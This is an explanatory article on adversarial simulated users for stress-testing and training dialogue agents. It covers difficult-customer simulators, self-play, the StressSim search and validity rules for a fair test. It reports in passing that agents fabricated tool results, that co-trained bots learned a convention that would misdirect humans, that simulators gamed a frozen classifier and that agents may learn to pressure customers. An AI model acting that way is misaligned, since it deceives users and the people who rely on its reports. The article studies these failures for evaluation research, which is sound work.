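# Adversarial partners for dialogue systems: stress-testing and training in negotiation, debate and service conversations

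## Dialogue systems, simulated users and learning by self-play

A dialogue system is a program that converses over several turns to complete a task or reach a goal, such as booking a train, changing an order, haggling over a price or arguing one side of a question. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) divides the classical design into four modules, which extract the user's intent, track the state of the conversation, choose the next action and put that action into words. In current systems, a single large language model does most of this work and calls software tools to search a database or write to it. Testing such a system with people is slow and expensive, so developers usually have a second program, called a user simulator, play the customer. They can also turn the simulator into an adversary by optimising it to make the system fail, out-bargain it or out-argue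 it, and then use the resulting conversations to test or train the system.

In an invented but ordinary case, a customer wants a hotel room in Cambridge for two people, for two nights from Friday, under £120, with parking. A helpful simulated customer puts all of that in the opening message. The agent searches and books a match, and a database check confirms that the booking is right. A second simulated customer has the same goal but mentions the car only after the agent has read back a confirmation number. By then the agent has booked a hotel without parking. It replies that it has added a note about the car, leaves the booking as it is and closes the conversation. The task fails even though the customer told no lies, never changed the request and supplied every fact the agent needed.

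Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, searched for simulated customers who are difficult but keep their assigned goal. Their search can produce several tactics, including revealing information late. On simulated retail-service tasks, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had on average a 32% chance of completing the same task in all four attempts with a standard simulated customer, compared with 10% with the customers found by the search.

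Two questions follow, and they are easy to confuse. Does an adversary find failures that ordinary tests miss? Does training against that adversary make the system more robust, so that it still performs well with partners who behave differently from those it was built with?

An adversary's success at exposing faults is little evidence that training against it will make an agent robust. One failed conversation proves that a fault exists, but robustness also depends on how the agent handles conversations that were never tested. Suppose developers train a hotel-booking agent against a simulated customer who mentions parking late in the conversation, until the agent stops failing. The agent may have learned to recheck the whole request before booking. It may instead have learned to ask everyone about parking, which works against this adversary but doesn't help a customer who mentions a dog late.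 Or it may now demand five confirmations before every booking, which makes ordinary customers give up. All three agents could get the same score against the adversary that trained them.

### Where simulated users come from

Simulated users are older than large language models. In the agenda-based simulators of the 2000s, a programmer gave the simulated user a goal and a stack of pending actions, and hand-written rules governed all its behaviour. Each turn, the simulated user took the next action from the top of the stack. The rules added an answer to the stack when the system asked a question, and a correction when it misunderstood. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) recounts that neural networks replaced parts of these simulators from about 2016, and that more recently most researchers have prompted a language model to play a user with a given goal. *ARGUS* (2026)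 still uses an explicit agenda, which a controller updates at each turn, but has a language model write the sentences.

Prompting an assistant model to play a customer is easy, but the resulting customer is strangely agreeable. Companies train assistants to write complete, well-organised, unambiguous text and to go along with whoever they are talking to, and prompting them to play a user doesn't remove these habits. Real users type as little as they can, leave things out and stay stubborn about what they want. Naous and colleagues showed the problem with a simple test. The simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. A simulator that stays in its role should not give one. GPT-4o stayed in role in only 39% of trials. UserLM-8b, a much smaller model that they had trained on the user's side of about 344,000 real conversations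 with ChatGPT, did so in 94%.

The evidence for their slogan, that better assistants make worse simulators, comes from only a handful of models. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators and support the weaker claim that greater general capability does not reliably produce a more faithful simulated user. Their study is also the best direct measurement of how agreeable simulated customers affect test results. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, then ran the simulators on the same tasks against the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and scored higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Differences in how the customers wrote may explain this. Only 1% of GPT-4o's turns as a customer were short, against 29% of the people's turns, and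 49% were polite, against 15%. The simulators also tended to hand over names, email addresses and order numbers at once. The people were crowd workers playing a part, so 63.6% is only an estimate of how often the agent would succeed with real customers.

A simulator can lower an assistant's score without being more realistic. When Naous and colleagues replaced a GPT-4o user with UserLM-8b in mathematics and coding conversations, the assistant's score fell from 74.6% to 57.4%, and they interpreted the lower score as a more realistic estimate. But UserLM-8b added demands that were not in the assigned task far more often than the GPT-4o user did. On the airline and retail tasks, agents also scored lower with UserLM-8b than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attributed to the model's poor understanding of its instructions. The same weakness may well explain some of the 17-point drop in mathematics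 and coding. Telling a prompted model to behave more like a person is not enough either. When Zhou and colleagues wrote such a prompt based on their findings, some of the model's habits became more like people's, but its overall resemblance to them got worse.

### Learning from how a conversation ends

Developers mostly train dialogue systems with reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to pick its next utterance from the conversation so far. The policy is usually a language model, and training changes its weights. A rollout is one complete conversation. The reward is the number that training tries to increase, and it can arrive at every turn or once at the end. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Dialogue Model Training Via Reinforcement Learning*, Papangelis, Wang and colleagues (2019) used a typical reward for restaurant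 enquiries. It was positive if the caller got a suitable restaurant and all the requested details, and negative if not, with a small deduction per turn to discourage rambling.

Many recent projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. Its older relative PPO needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares rollouts with each other. The agent holds G conversations from the same starting point, say with the same customer and the same goal, and these earn rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of conversation i is

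$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Training then makes the agent's utterances more likely if they come from a conversation with a positive advantage and less likely if the advantage is negative, within limits on how far one update may move the policy.

Suppose the hotel agent holds four conversations and the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages come out at +1, −1, −1, +1. (Software that divides by n−1 when it computes the standard deviation gives 0.87 in place of 1, with the same signs.)

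A group with rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 gives +1.73 for the lone success and −0.58 for each failure, so training pushes hard towards something that worked once in four tries. This helps when training an adversary to find rare failures, but it hurts when the success was a mistake by the LLM judge, a language model that grades the conversation in place of a person. If all four rewards are equal, every numerator is zero. *OR Else* (2026) describes the usual fix, a small constant in the denominator, which prevents division by zero but leaves every result at zero. The agent therefore learns nothing through this formula from a partner who always or never defeats it.

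Another problem is that when the reward comes only at the end, every word the agent produced in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the agent asked four sensible questions and then botched the booking, the update makes the sensible questions less likely too. Training can separate the good turns from the bad ones only by comparing rollouts over many groups.

### When the partner learns too

All those conversations need a second participant. Gao and colleagues noted that real users are too expensive for most purposes, and *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that the usual substitute is still a language model playing a role. Agreeable simulated customers are therefore used to train dialogue systems as well as to test them.

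The simplest arrangement is a frozen partner, whose weights stay fixed while the other side learns. This is stable, but it gives the learner time to find the partner's quirks. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, met this problem while training a simulated user with GRPO. Part of the reward came from a classifier that separated real users' messages from simulated ones. With the classifier frozen, the simulator reached the maximum score for naturalness within 75 training steps by writing fewer, much longer messages. So they retrained the classifier every 25 steps, half on the newest conversations and half on older ones. The finished simulator, UserLM-2.0, produced valid conversations for 46.2% of test tasks, against 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. The improvement is large, but the test is lenient, because a conversation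 counts as natural if any one of three detectors classifies it as human. A classifier is not a conversational partner, but a learner can exploit a frozen simulated customer in a similar way.

The alternative is to let both sides change. In self-play an agent converses with a copy of itself, current or earlier. In co-training two separate policies, such as a customer and a clerk, learn from their conversations with each other. Either way the learner loses something that the standard theory of reinforcement learning takes for granted, namely an environment that obeys the same rules from one day to the next. Leave tool calls aside, and write h for the conversation so far, a for the agent's utterance and u for the partner's reply. The next state h′ is just h with a and u added, so after k training updates

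$$P_k(h' \mid h, a) = \pi_k^{\text{partner}}(u \mid h, a)$$

The partner's policy is the environment. That environment doesn't depend on k when the partner is fixed, but if the partner is learning too, the same utterance in the same situation can lead to a different outcome later in training.

*Two Approaches to Building Collaborative, Task-Oriented Dialog Agents through Self-Play* (Arkhangorodsky, Fang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. The paper calls the method self-play, but it is co-training in the sense used here because the two bots have separate policies. A passenger bot has a destination, Starbucks or Peet's, and names one of the two. A driver bot, which cannot see the destination, drives to one of them. Both bots get −1 if the driver goes to the wrong café. If it goes to the right one, both get +1.1 if the passenger named that café and +1.0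 if the passenger named the other.

If the passenger names the true destination with probability p, a driver that obeys earns 2.1p − 1 on average, and a driver that does the opposite earns 1 − 2p. Obeying is therefore better when p is above 20/41, just under a half, and disobeying is better when p is below it. At p = 0.8, obeying earns 0.68 and disobeying earns −0.6, while at p = 0.2 they earn −0.58 and 0.6. Because the passenger is also learning, p changes during training, and a strategy that worked at one point can lose later even though the driver and the scoring have not changed.

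With a basic policy-gradient method, 97 of 100 training runs ended with an honest passenger bot and an obedient driver bot. The other three ended in what the researchers call "opposite day", where the passenger always names the wrong café and the driver always goes to the other one. With PPO, 16 of 100 runs ended in opposite day. This strategy earns +1.0, nearly the full reward, but a driver that learned it would take every human passenger to the wrong place.

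Learning alongside a partner that is also learning gets harder when the agents exchange real sentences instead of choosing between two buttons. Papangelis and colleagues trained a restaurant-seeker and an information-provider together, using an algorithm that learns quickly while it is losing and slowly while it is winning. It beat their supervised baselines, but deep policy-gradient methods did not, even when the researchers adjusted the training to allow for the changing partner. Those networks were small by today's standards, so the result may not apply to current models.

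### What each side stands to gain

The guarantees that self-play training can offer depend on the rewards. In a zero-sum game, such as chess or Go, one side's gain is the other's loss. When such a game has two players, an equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing theirs alone. Playing an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain average result against any opponent, including one not encountered in training. This is a large part of why self-play has worked so well in backgammon, Go and two-player poker.

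The guarantee does not hold in general-sum games, where both sides can gain or both can lose. The café game is an extreme case because the two bots share every reward, yet it has seven equilibria, with payoffs from just above zero to +1.1. When a driver that follows instructions is paired with a passenger from another training run that gives reversed instructions, they score −1 every time, although each did well with its own partner. This failure to transfer between partners recurs in later experiments.

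Ordinary service conversations are close to the café game, since customer and agent both want the booking to go through. Rewarding an adversarial customer for the agent's failure makes the game nearly zero-sum. The easiest way for the customer to win is then to never say what it wants, so researchers need rules about what a difficult user may do. Bargaining falls between these two cases, because every pound off the price moves from seller to buyer, but both may be worse off if the talks collapse.

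### Five tasks that recur

MultiWOZ is a collection of conversations in which people book restaurants, hotels, taxis and trains, often several in one conversation. It lacks a complete working booking system, so Shim, Song and colleagues built one for *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025). Their system lets a live agent make the bookings, then compares the resulting database with the correct one.

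The benchmark τ-bench (tau-bench), which supplied the airline and retail tasks above, gives an agent a customer database, a set of tools and a company's rules. A language model plays the customer from written instructions, and the agent passes if the final database exactly matches the expected one. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, human customers rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed this test as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Customers may therefore not notice a change in an agent's τ-bench score.

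In Deal or No Deal, two players divide a few books, hats and balls, and neither knows what the items are worth to the other. Lewis and colleagues used it in 2017 to train a negotiator against a partner model whose parameters were fixed. In CraigslistBargain, a buyer and a seller haggle over the price of an item from a real online listing. In Persuasion for Good, one participant tries to persuade the other to donate part of their pay for the session to a children's charity.

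## Deciding what a difficult user may do

An adversary rewarded only for the agent's failure can win by making the task impossible. In the hotel example, the simulated customer writes "Hi, I need a hotel" and answers every later question with "somewhere nice". No agent can book the right room, so the best and worst agents all score zero, and the transcripts show no faults that a developer could fix. Training with GRPO doesn't help either, because the customer always wins and every attempt gets the same reward.

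Let S(A, u) be the success rate of agent A with user u. The adversary looks through some set U of possible users for the one that makes S smallest:

$$S_{\text{worst}}(A) = \min_{u \in U} S(A,u)$$

If U includes the customer who never names a city, this minimum is zero for every agent, so the test's value depends on which users the tester leaves in U.

Some exclusions are obvious. A customer who gives a false email address makes the account lookup fail. A customer who switches from Cambridge to Oxford at the last minute may get what they asked for, but the agent still fails because the database check compares the booking with the original goal. The customer who mentions parking after the confirmation is harder to classify. If the hotel allows free cancellation, the agent can cancel and rebook, and is at fault if it doesn't. If the booking is non-refundable, nobody could complete the task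 at that point, and the tester has to decide whether a careful agent would have asked about a car earlier. A useful rule of thumb is to ask whether a competent human clerk with the same tools and company rules could have served the customer.

### Three kinds of adversary

A valid difficult user is hard to serve but wants the task done, supplies the facts the task requires, and behaves as a real person plausibly might. Conversations with such users show whether an agent can complete legitimate tasks under bad conditions.

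A self-interested opponent wants a good deal for itself. A buyer haggling over a used bicycle may hide the most they would pay, bluff about a cheaper offer and walk away. The tester measures how well the agent protects its own side, using the price agreed or the share of points won. Withholding information is allowed, and ending without a deal may be the right result if the most the buyer would pay is less than the least the seller would accept.

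A malicious user wants something the agent should refuse, such as another customer's address or a refund for an order they never placed. These conversations test the agent's safeguards, so the agent fails if it completes the request.

"I don't have that card any more, so send the refund to this account" may come from a customer who has lost a wallet or from a thief with a stolen order number. If the tester pools conversations with both kinds of user, an agent that refuses every refund can get a respectable average because it stops every thief, and so can an agent that grants every refund, because it does well with honest customers. The tester therefore needs to give each simulated user a goal, show that goal to the grader but not to the agent, and score each kind of adversary separately.

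A user can be rude without being malicious. Shim and colleagues drew their list of difficult behaviours from marketing research on troublesome customers and from logs of people talking to chatbots. Their simulated customers insult the agent and threaten to sue, but they are still trying to get train tickets. The list excludes fraud and, on ethical grounds, attempts to get toxic content from the model.

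### Difficult customers who still supply the facts

Shim and colleagues, who presented their simulator at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, started with a cooperative customer played by GPT-4.1-mini and made the customer difficult in four ways.

- **Unavailable requests.** The customer asks for something that the agent's tools cannot do, such as a window seat when the booking tool has no seat option. A language model writes three such wishes and adds them to the goal, on the understanding that the agent should fulfil them only if it can.
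- **Tangents.** The customer brings up unrelated questions, opinions and anecdotes, based on a randomly chosen persona, and complains if the agent ignores them.
- **Impatience.** The customer may lose their temper when the agent reports a failure, or when it has all the facts and still hasn't finished. Each such event makes an outburst more likely, and after the first one the customer stays cynical.
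- **Fragments.** The customer writes "Book train, 2", or sends a message before finishing it, as in "I want to res".

The simulator needs extra steps to keep these customers valid. It first splits the goal into pieces, such as the day, the number of passengers and the latest arrival time. After each customer message, a tracker ticks off the pieces it contained. If a message breaks off before the number of passengers, that piece stays unticked and the customer still has to supply it. If the customer tries to leave with pieces still missing, another model adds them to the message. A separate check stops the customer from saying "yes, go ahead" and leaving before the agent can make the booking. Finally, GPT-4o-mini reads all of the customer's messages, and the researchers rerun the conversation if it finds a piece missing.

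They tested five agents on 89 MultiWOZ tasks and 157 τ-bench tasks, with four attempts at each. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, both as an average over the five agents and for GPT-4.1-mini, the strongest of them.

| Simulated customer | MultiWOZ, five agents | τ-bench, five agents | MultiWOZ, GPT-4.1-mini | τ-bench, GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 61.0 | 29.7 | 92.7 | 45.5 |
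| Unavailable requests | 54.1 | 26.7 | 89.3 | 41.7 |
| Tangents | 46.6 | 22.7 | 89.3 | 39.5 |
| Impatience | 55.1 | 26.8 | 90.7 | 45.1 |
| Fragments | 49.5 | 27.8 | 88.2 | 45.4 |

Tangents lowered agents' scores the most. Shim and colleagues report an average drop of 29.1% relative to each agent's score with cooperative customers, which is 10.7 percentage points. In two of the 40 comparisons between a difficult and a cooperative customer, the agent scored higher with the difficult one. For example, GPT-4.1-nano's MultiWOZ score rose from 23.6% to 26.7% with impatient customers.

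The failures are more useful to a developer than the averages because they differ by user behaviour. When no tool could fulfil a request, several agents kept fetching documentation they had already read. Qwen3-235B rarely did this, but instead invented 1.13 tool results per MultiWOZ conversation, compared with 0.33 with cooperative customers. Fragmentary messages led agents to call tools with parameters that don't exist. This happened often in MultiWOZ, where an agent has to look up the documentation, and almost never in τ-bench, where the documentation is already in the prompt.

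With customers who went off on tangents, agents more often failed to make a booking at all. This is partly due to the test's design. An agent that ignores an anecdote receives a complaint, which takes up another exchange, and the conversation ends after 30 steps. GPT-4.1-nano drew the most complaints and ran out of steps in 44% of these MultiWOZ conversations, compared with 15% with cooperative customers. Shim and colleagues raised the limit to 50 steps for the two weakest agents to see whether the gap would close. Qwen3-30B rose from 27.2% to 34.6% with tangents, still below its 47.8% with cooperative customers, so a lack of steps explains only part of its drop.

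Impatient customers made every agent apologise more. Shim and colleagues argue that the apologies use up steps and may annoy the customer further. This fits Llama-3.1-70B, which apologised in 35% of its MultiWOZ messages and lost 15 points, but not GPT-4.1-nano, which apologised in 36% and scored slightly higher than before.

The published scores also leave out how often agents hand impatient customers over to a human, a failure that a company would want to know about. In an earlier trial of 240 conversations on τ-bench, GPT-4.1-mini handed over cooperative customers 17 times and impatient ones 87 times. Agents used the handover option so often that it obscured everything else, so the researchers removed it, along with eight tasks in which handing over was the right answer.

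Telling a model to be difficult does not have the same effect. Shim and colleagues compared their simulator with one that was only given a description of the behaviours in its prompt. When customers combined tangents and fragments, GPT-4.1-mini completed 87.6% of MultiWOZ tasks with the prompted simulator and 76.1% with theirs, although the two simulators delivered the required facts on the first attempt about equally often. Human annotators found the customers from Shim and colleagues' simulator more realistic in roughly 70% of comparisons. But they compared the two simulators only with each other, so their preference is not evidence that either resembles real customers.

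### How often real customers behave like this

A test in which every customer digresses measures how badly digressions hurt. It doesn't measure how often the agent will fail in service, which also depends on how common such customers are. If a fraction w_b of customers shows behaviour b, and the agent succeeds with them at rate S_b, then

$$S_{\text{overall}} = \sum_b w_b\, S_b$$

Qwen3-235B succeeded on 77.8% of MultiWOZ attempts with cooperative customers and on 57.3% with digressing ones. If 80% of customers were cooperative and 5% were of each difficult kind, its overall success rate would be 75.2%. The 20-point drop matters a great deal to digressing customers but lowers the overall rate by only about one point.

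Nobody knows the true weights for most services, but the evidence suggests that the usual ones are wrong. The people in the study by Zhou and colleagues often wrote short messages, so any ordinary test should include terse users, and terseness hardly counts as adversarial. The agent in that study scored higher with most simulators than with people, so when a "difficult" simulator lowers an agent's score, part of the drop may just remove an advantage that the agent never had with real customers. A simulator can also lower the score by misunderstanding its instructions, as UserLM-8b seems to have done.

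Shim and colleagues also used their difficult customers for training. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to imitate 1,308 successful MultiWOZ conversations. When all the training conversations had cooperative customers, the model scored 91.6% with cooperative customers, 61.2% with customers who made unavailable requests and 73.0% with customers who wrote in fragments. When 60% of the same number of conversations had difficult customers, those scores rose to 93.5%, 85.7% and 78.4%. However, the same simulator produced the customers for training and testing, so the model may have learned how this simulator digresses or breaks off a sentence. The results don't show whether it would cope better with other difficult people.

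### Adversarial training that aims at realism

Researchers also use "adversarial" for a contest that does not involve the dialogue system. One model, the generator, plays the user, and a second, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the generated conversations from real ones. The generator is trained to produce conversations that the discriminator classifies as real. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. This training does not reward the generator for making the dialogue system fail, so if real users are easy to serve, a successful generator will be too.

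In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) applied this to Ash, a mental-health support chatbot. Six of them work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The conversations they used are too sensitive to release, so outsiders cannot repeat the work.

They began by fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on up to 160,000 sessions to predict what real users of Ash wrote. The model's input is a profile of the user, summaries of earlier sessions and a summary of the session it has to re-enact. They then ran three rounds of adversarial training, each with the same steps.

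1. The simulator holds conversations with a fixed set of chatbots.
2. A fresh discriminator, based on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, learns to separate these conversations from real ones. After each user message it gives a probability p that the session is real.
3. Each simulated message receives a reward equal to the change it causes in the log-odds of that probability:

$$r_t = \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} - \log\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}}$$

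4. At the messages with the highest and lowest rewards, the simulator writes eight alternatives. The best and worst form a pair, which the researchers keep only if the best has a positive reward and the worst a negative one.
5. The simulator learns to prefer the better message in each pair.

Suppose the discriminator's p is 50% and the simulated user writes a tidy paragraph thanking the chatbot for its insight. If p falls to 20%, the reward is −1.39. If the alternative "idk, just tired" would raise p to 60%, its reward is +0.41, and the two messages form a usable pair. Because the reward is based on log-odds, the same increase in p is also worth more near certainty. Moving p from 90% to 95% gives 0.75, compared with 0.20 for moving it from 50% to 55%.

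The last step uses Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For a preferred message u_c and a rejected message u_r after conversation h, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(u_c \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u_c \mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi(u_r \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u_r \mid h)}\right]\right)$$

where π is the simulator in training, π_ref is its version from the previous round, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls when the simulator makes the preferred message more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than its predecessor did. Because the pairs stay fixed during a round, the simulator cannot keep probing the discriminator for weaknesses, as the simulator of Gul and colleagues did with a frozen classifier. Zhu and colleagues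 claim that this structure prevents such exploitation altogether. That seems too strong, since a pair can still reward a quirk of the discriminator that produced it.

The discriminators did perform worse with each round. Their Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 100 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing, fell at the tenth turn of the conversation from 80.1 before adversarial training to 58.3, 51.3 and 33.9 after successive rounds. The final score corresponds to about two correct answers in three if the errors are evenly spread, though Zhu and colleagues describe it as near-random. People were easier to fool. Four annotators saw pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and picked the wrong one as real 33% of the time before adversarial training and 45% after the third round, compared with 50% for guessing. Each percentage is based on only 100 judgments.

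### Does a realistic user predict real failures?

Testing depends more on whether simulated users provoke the same failures as real ones. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 look for more than 35 kinds of problem in the chatbots' messages, from dismissive remarks to ignoring a request to end the session. It flagged 3.02% of messages in real conversations. When general-purpose models with only a prompt played the users, it flagged between 0.98% and 2.54%. With simulators fine-tuned on real sessions, it flagged between 3.07% and 3.31%, even before any adversarial training. Imitating real users was therefore enough to expose problems at about the same rate as in real conversations, including many that the agreeable prompted users had missed.

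The adversarial rounds helped with a different task, predicting which chatbots have more problems. Across 14 chatbots, the correlation between simulated and real problem rates was 0.528 before these rounds, compared with 0.629 for a prompted Llama model. It rose to 0.818 after the second round and fell to 0.781 after the third. The simulated mix of problems also came closer to the real one. These are good results for a simulator, but 14 chatbots is a small sample. A conventional 95% interval around 0.818 is about 0.51 to 0.94, and 0.818 is the best result of three versions.

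The LLM judge is a weaker part of the method. A person who reviewed 100 real sessions agreed with only 45.2% of the problems that GPT-5 had flagged, although GPT-5 missed just 14.3% of the problems that the person found. Because the same judge graded real and simulated conversations, some of its errors will cancel out in the comparison, unless the way simulated users write changes how it grades.

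Zhu and colleagues also checked the simulator against an experiment on real users. The company had fine-tuned three chatbots on simulator-generated examples of problems to try to reduce those problems. In simulation, the problem rate rose for all three. With real users it rose significantly for one, from 2.71% to 3.56%, rose slightly for another, and fell slightly for the third, from 1.54% to 1.42%. The paper describes the directions as consistent, but the simulated and real changes match in direction for only two of the three chatbots. The experiment also can't count in favour of DIAL, because the comparison used the simulator from before the adversarial rounds. It does show that, in this case, the simulator exposed problems at a realistic rate, but training on its output did not improve the chatbots.

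### Users who give in too easily

A simulated user can also spoil a test by giving up its goal. Suppose the hotel agent replies, "There's only one room left, without parking, and three people are looking at it." A customer who needs parking should decline, but a simulator built on an agreeable assistant may accept and thank the agent. A grader who relies on the customer's satisfaction will then record a success, and an agent that trains with such customers may learn to pressure them.

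Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UserLM-R1*, built a test for this weakness at the Chinese delivery company Meituan. Their adversarial set reverses the usual roles by having the agent put pressure on the simulated user, which is under test. Its 220 cases cover 11 strategies, including false urgency and appeals to sunk costs, that the agent uses to try to make the user abandon a goal or accept a worse deal.

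Zhang and colleagues also trained a simulator, UserLM-R1, to resist the agent. Before each reply, it writes out the agent's apparent goal, the user's remaining concerns and any changes in the user's trust, patience and mood. They first trained it on examples of such reasoning and then applied GRPO, with a reward that included spotting traps and answering them with a counter-argument. In turn-by-turn grading, the larger version scored 74.5 for strategy, against 52.9 for Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size, and 59.1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of that lead is unsurprising, because they had rewarded much the same skill in training. The advantage disappeared over whole conversations, where DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, had a total score of 73.6 and UserLM-R1 had 73.5.

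Some real customers fall for false urgency, so a simulated user who resists every sales tactic is unrealistic. A user who can be fooled also provides a better test of whether an agent manipulates people, provided that the grader compares the outcome with the user's original goal instead of asking whether the user is happy.

### What to write down before the first test

A tester who sets the rules after seeing the failures will be tempted to call the embarrassing failures unfair. Writing the rules down before testing avoids this, and the hotel example shows how specific they need to be.

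The document first lists the permitted behaviours and their limits. The customer may write in fragments, complain, digress twice and mention the car late, but only while the agent can still change the booking. The customer may not lie about the dates, swap Cambridge for Oxford or leave while the agent is waiting for an answer. If the tester wants to estimate everyday performance, the document must also state how often each behaviour occurs and give a source for that figure.

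A simulator needs a rule for who brings up the required information. In Shim and colleagues' simulator, the customer adds any missing facts before leaving, so an agent that never asks about parking is told about it anyway. This is fair to the agent but hides its failure to ask. A stricter simulator has the customer give these facts only when asked. A tester who chooses this rule cannot discard every conversation with a missing fact, because those are the conversations in which the agent forgot to ask.

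The next step is to judge whether each conversation followed the rules. With thousands of conversations, an LLM will usually do this, and it should see the goal, the rules and the transcript but not whether the agent passed. Even a few invalid conversations that the judge accepts can make up a large share of the recorded failures. Suppose it accepts 1,000 conversations, of which 50 are invalid. If the agent fails in all 50 and in 10% of the 950 valid ones, the tester records 145 failures. About a third of these come from the simulator breaking the rules, even though the judge was right about 95% of the conversations it accepted. An adversary that searches for failures will raise this proportion, because invalid conversations are the easiest way to make an agent fail.

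People therefore have to check the judge, and they should concentrate on the failures it accepted. Shim and colleagues compared their judge with one graduate student on 40 conversations and found a correlation of 0.77, which means roughly 35 agreements if the errors were evenly spread. They also examined 37 of 1,230 conversations, all rejected by the judge, and found that 18 were fine. Those mistakes required only a rerun. Accepting a conversation in which the customer never gave the date is the dangerous mistake, and the 40-conversation check included only 20 conversations in which all the facts had come across. If reviewers read 100 randomly chosen failures and find no invalid ones, the true share of invalid failures is probably below 3%. At least two people should read the same conversations independently, since we cannot expect a judge to agree with people more closely than they agree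 with each other.

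## Searching for conversations in which a fixed system fails

Shim and colleagues wrote their four kinds of difficult customer by hand, so their test can find only the faults that those four trigger. Another approach that takes little effort is to tell a simulated user to be uncooperative. *ChatChecker* (2025) did this with two dialogue systems and provoked more breakdowns than with a standard simulated user. Neither kind of customer adapts to the agent being tested. A search adapts by trying many ways of being difficult on one agent, whose weights and instructions stay fixed, and keeping those that work.

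### How StressSim builds a difficult customer

Sharma and colleagues call their search StressSim. Its simulated customer has three parts, all run on GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. A goal tracker splits the customer's goal into sub-goals and, during the conversation, marks each one as not attempted, in progress, completed, failed or spoiled by the customer's own error. For the customer's next turn, a planner uses the goal, the conversation and the tracker's list to decide which facts to give, what to ask, what tone to take, whether to make a deliberate mistake and whether to leave. A generator then writes the message from the plan alone, without access to the conversation.

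The search changes nothing except the planner's instructions. These describe tactics, such as asking for one missing detail at a time, and may not contain facts from the task. An LLM judge decides whether each conversation was valid. The validity indicator C is 1 if the customer supplied or confirmed every required fact, sounded natural, stayed consistent, let the task progress, avoided excessive repetition and kept pursuing the goal. If any of these fails, C is 0. The adversary's score for a task with m sub-tasks is

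$$R_{\text{adv}} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S_j \;-\; \beta\,(1-C)$$

where S_j is 1 if the agent completed sub-task j and 0 if it did not, and β is the penalty for an invalid conversation, set to 5. If the conversation is valid and the agent completes two of four sub-tasks, the adversary scores −0.5. If the conversation is invalid, it scores −5 at most, even when the agent completes nothing. The worst possible valid conversation scores −1, so breaking the rules never pays unless the judge fails to notice.

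Any β above 1 has this effect, and β = 2 and β = 10 put every pair of conversations in the same order. But Sharma and colleagues found that at β = 2, customers were valid on the first attempt less often than at β = 10 (90% against 98%) and did more damage. The ranking cannot have caused this difference. The model that rewrites the instructions is given the scores, so the larger numbers may change what it writes, or the difference may be due to chance.

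The search works like selective breeding. A language model writes several variants of a starting instruction, and each variant plays one conversation with the agent. The best valid variants become parents. The model reads each parent's score, failed sub-goals, any broken rules and excerpts from the conversation, then writes edited versions. Each edited version plays one conversation and competes with the parents for a place in the next round. After four rounds and 20 conversations, the top instruction becomes the adversary for that task. The search starts again for each task, so 50 tasks take about 1,000 search conversations per agent. No model's weights change, so this is not reinforcement learning, and the tester needs only ordinary paid access to the models.

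### Counting repeated successes

An agent that completes a refund on Monday and botches the same refund on Tuesday is unreliable, and two measures separate this from plain inability. Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. Then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The metric pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k estimates the chance that all k succeed. If four of five trials succeed, pass@1 is 0.8, the ordinary success rate. Any four of the five trials include at least one success, so pass@4 is 1. Only one of the five possible sets of four trials excludes the failure, so pass^4 is 0.2.

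With five trials per task, a task adds 1 to the pass^4 total if the agent always succeeds, 0.2 if it fails once, and nothing if it fails twice or more. An adversary that makes a reliable agent fail occasionally will therefore lower pass^4 much more than pass@1.

### What the search found

Sharma and colleagues took 50 tasks each from MultiWOZ and the retail and airline parts of τ-bench, and tested three agents on them: GPT-5.4-nano, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tested OpenAI's larger GPT-5.6 Sol on the retail tasks. They collected five valid conversations per task, discarding invalid ones and trying again up to 15 times.

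| Tasks and agent | pass@1, standard customer | pass@1, StressSim | pass^4, standard customer | pass^4, StressSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ, GPT-5.4-nano | 0.800 | 0.636 | 0.532 | 0.168 |
| MultiWOZ, Kimi K2.6 | 0.924 | 0.784 | 0.820 | 0.384 |
| MultiWOZ, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.940 | 0.856 | 0.916 | 0.620 |
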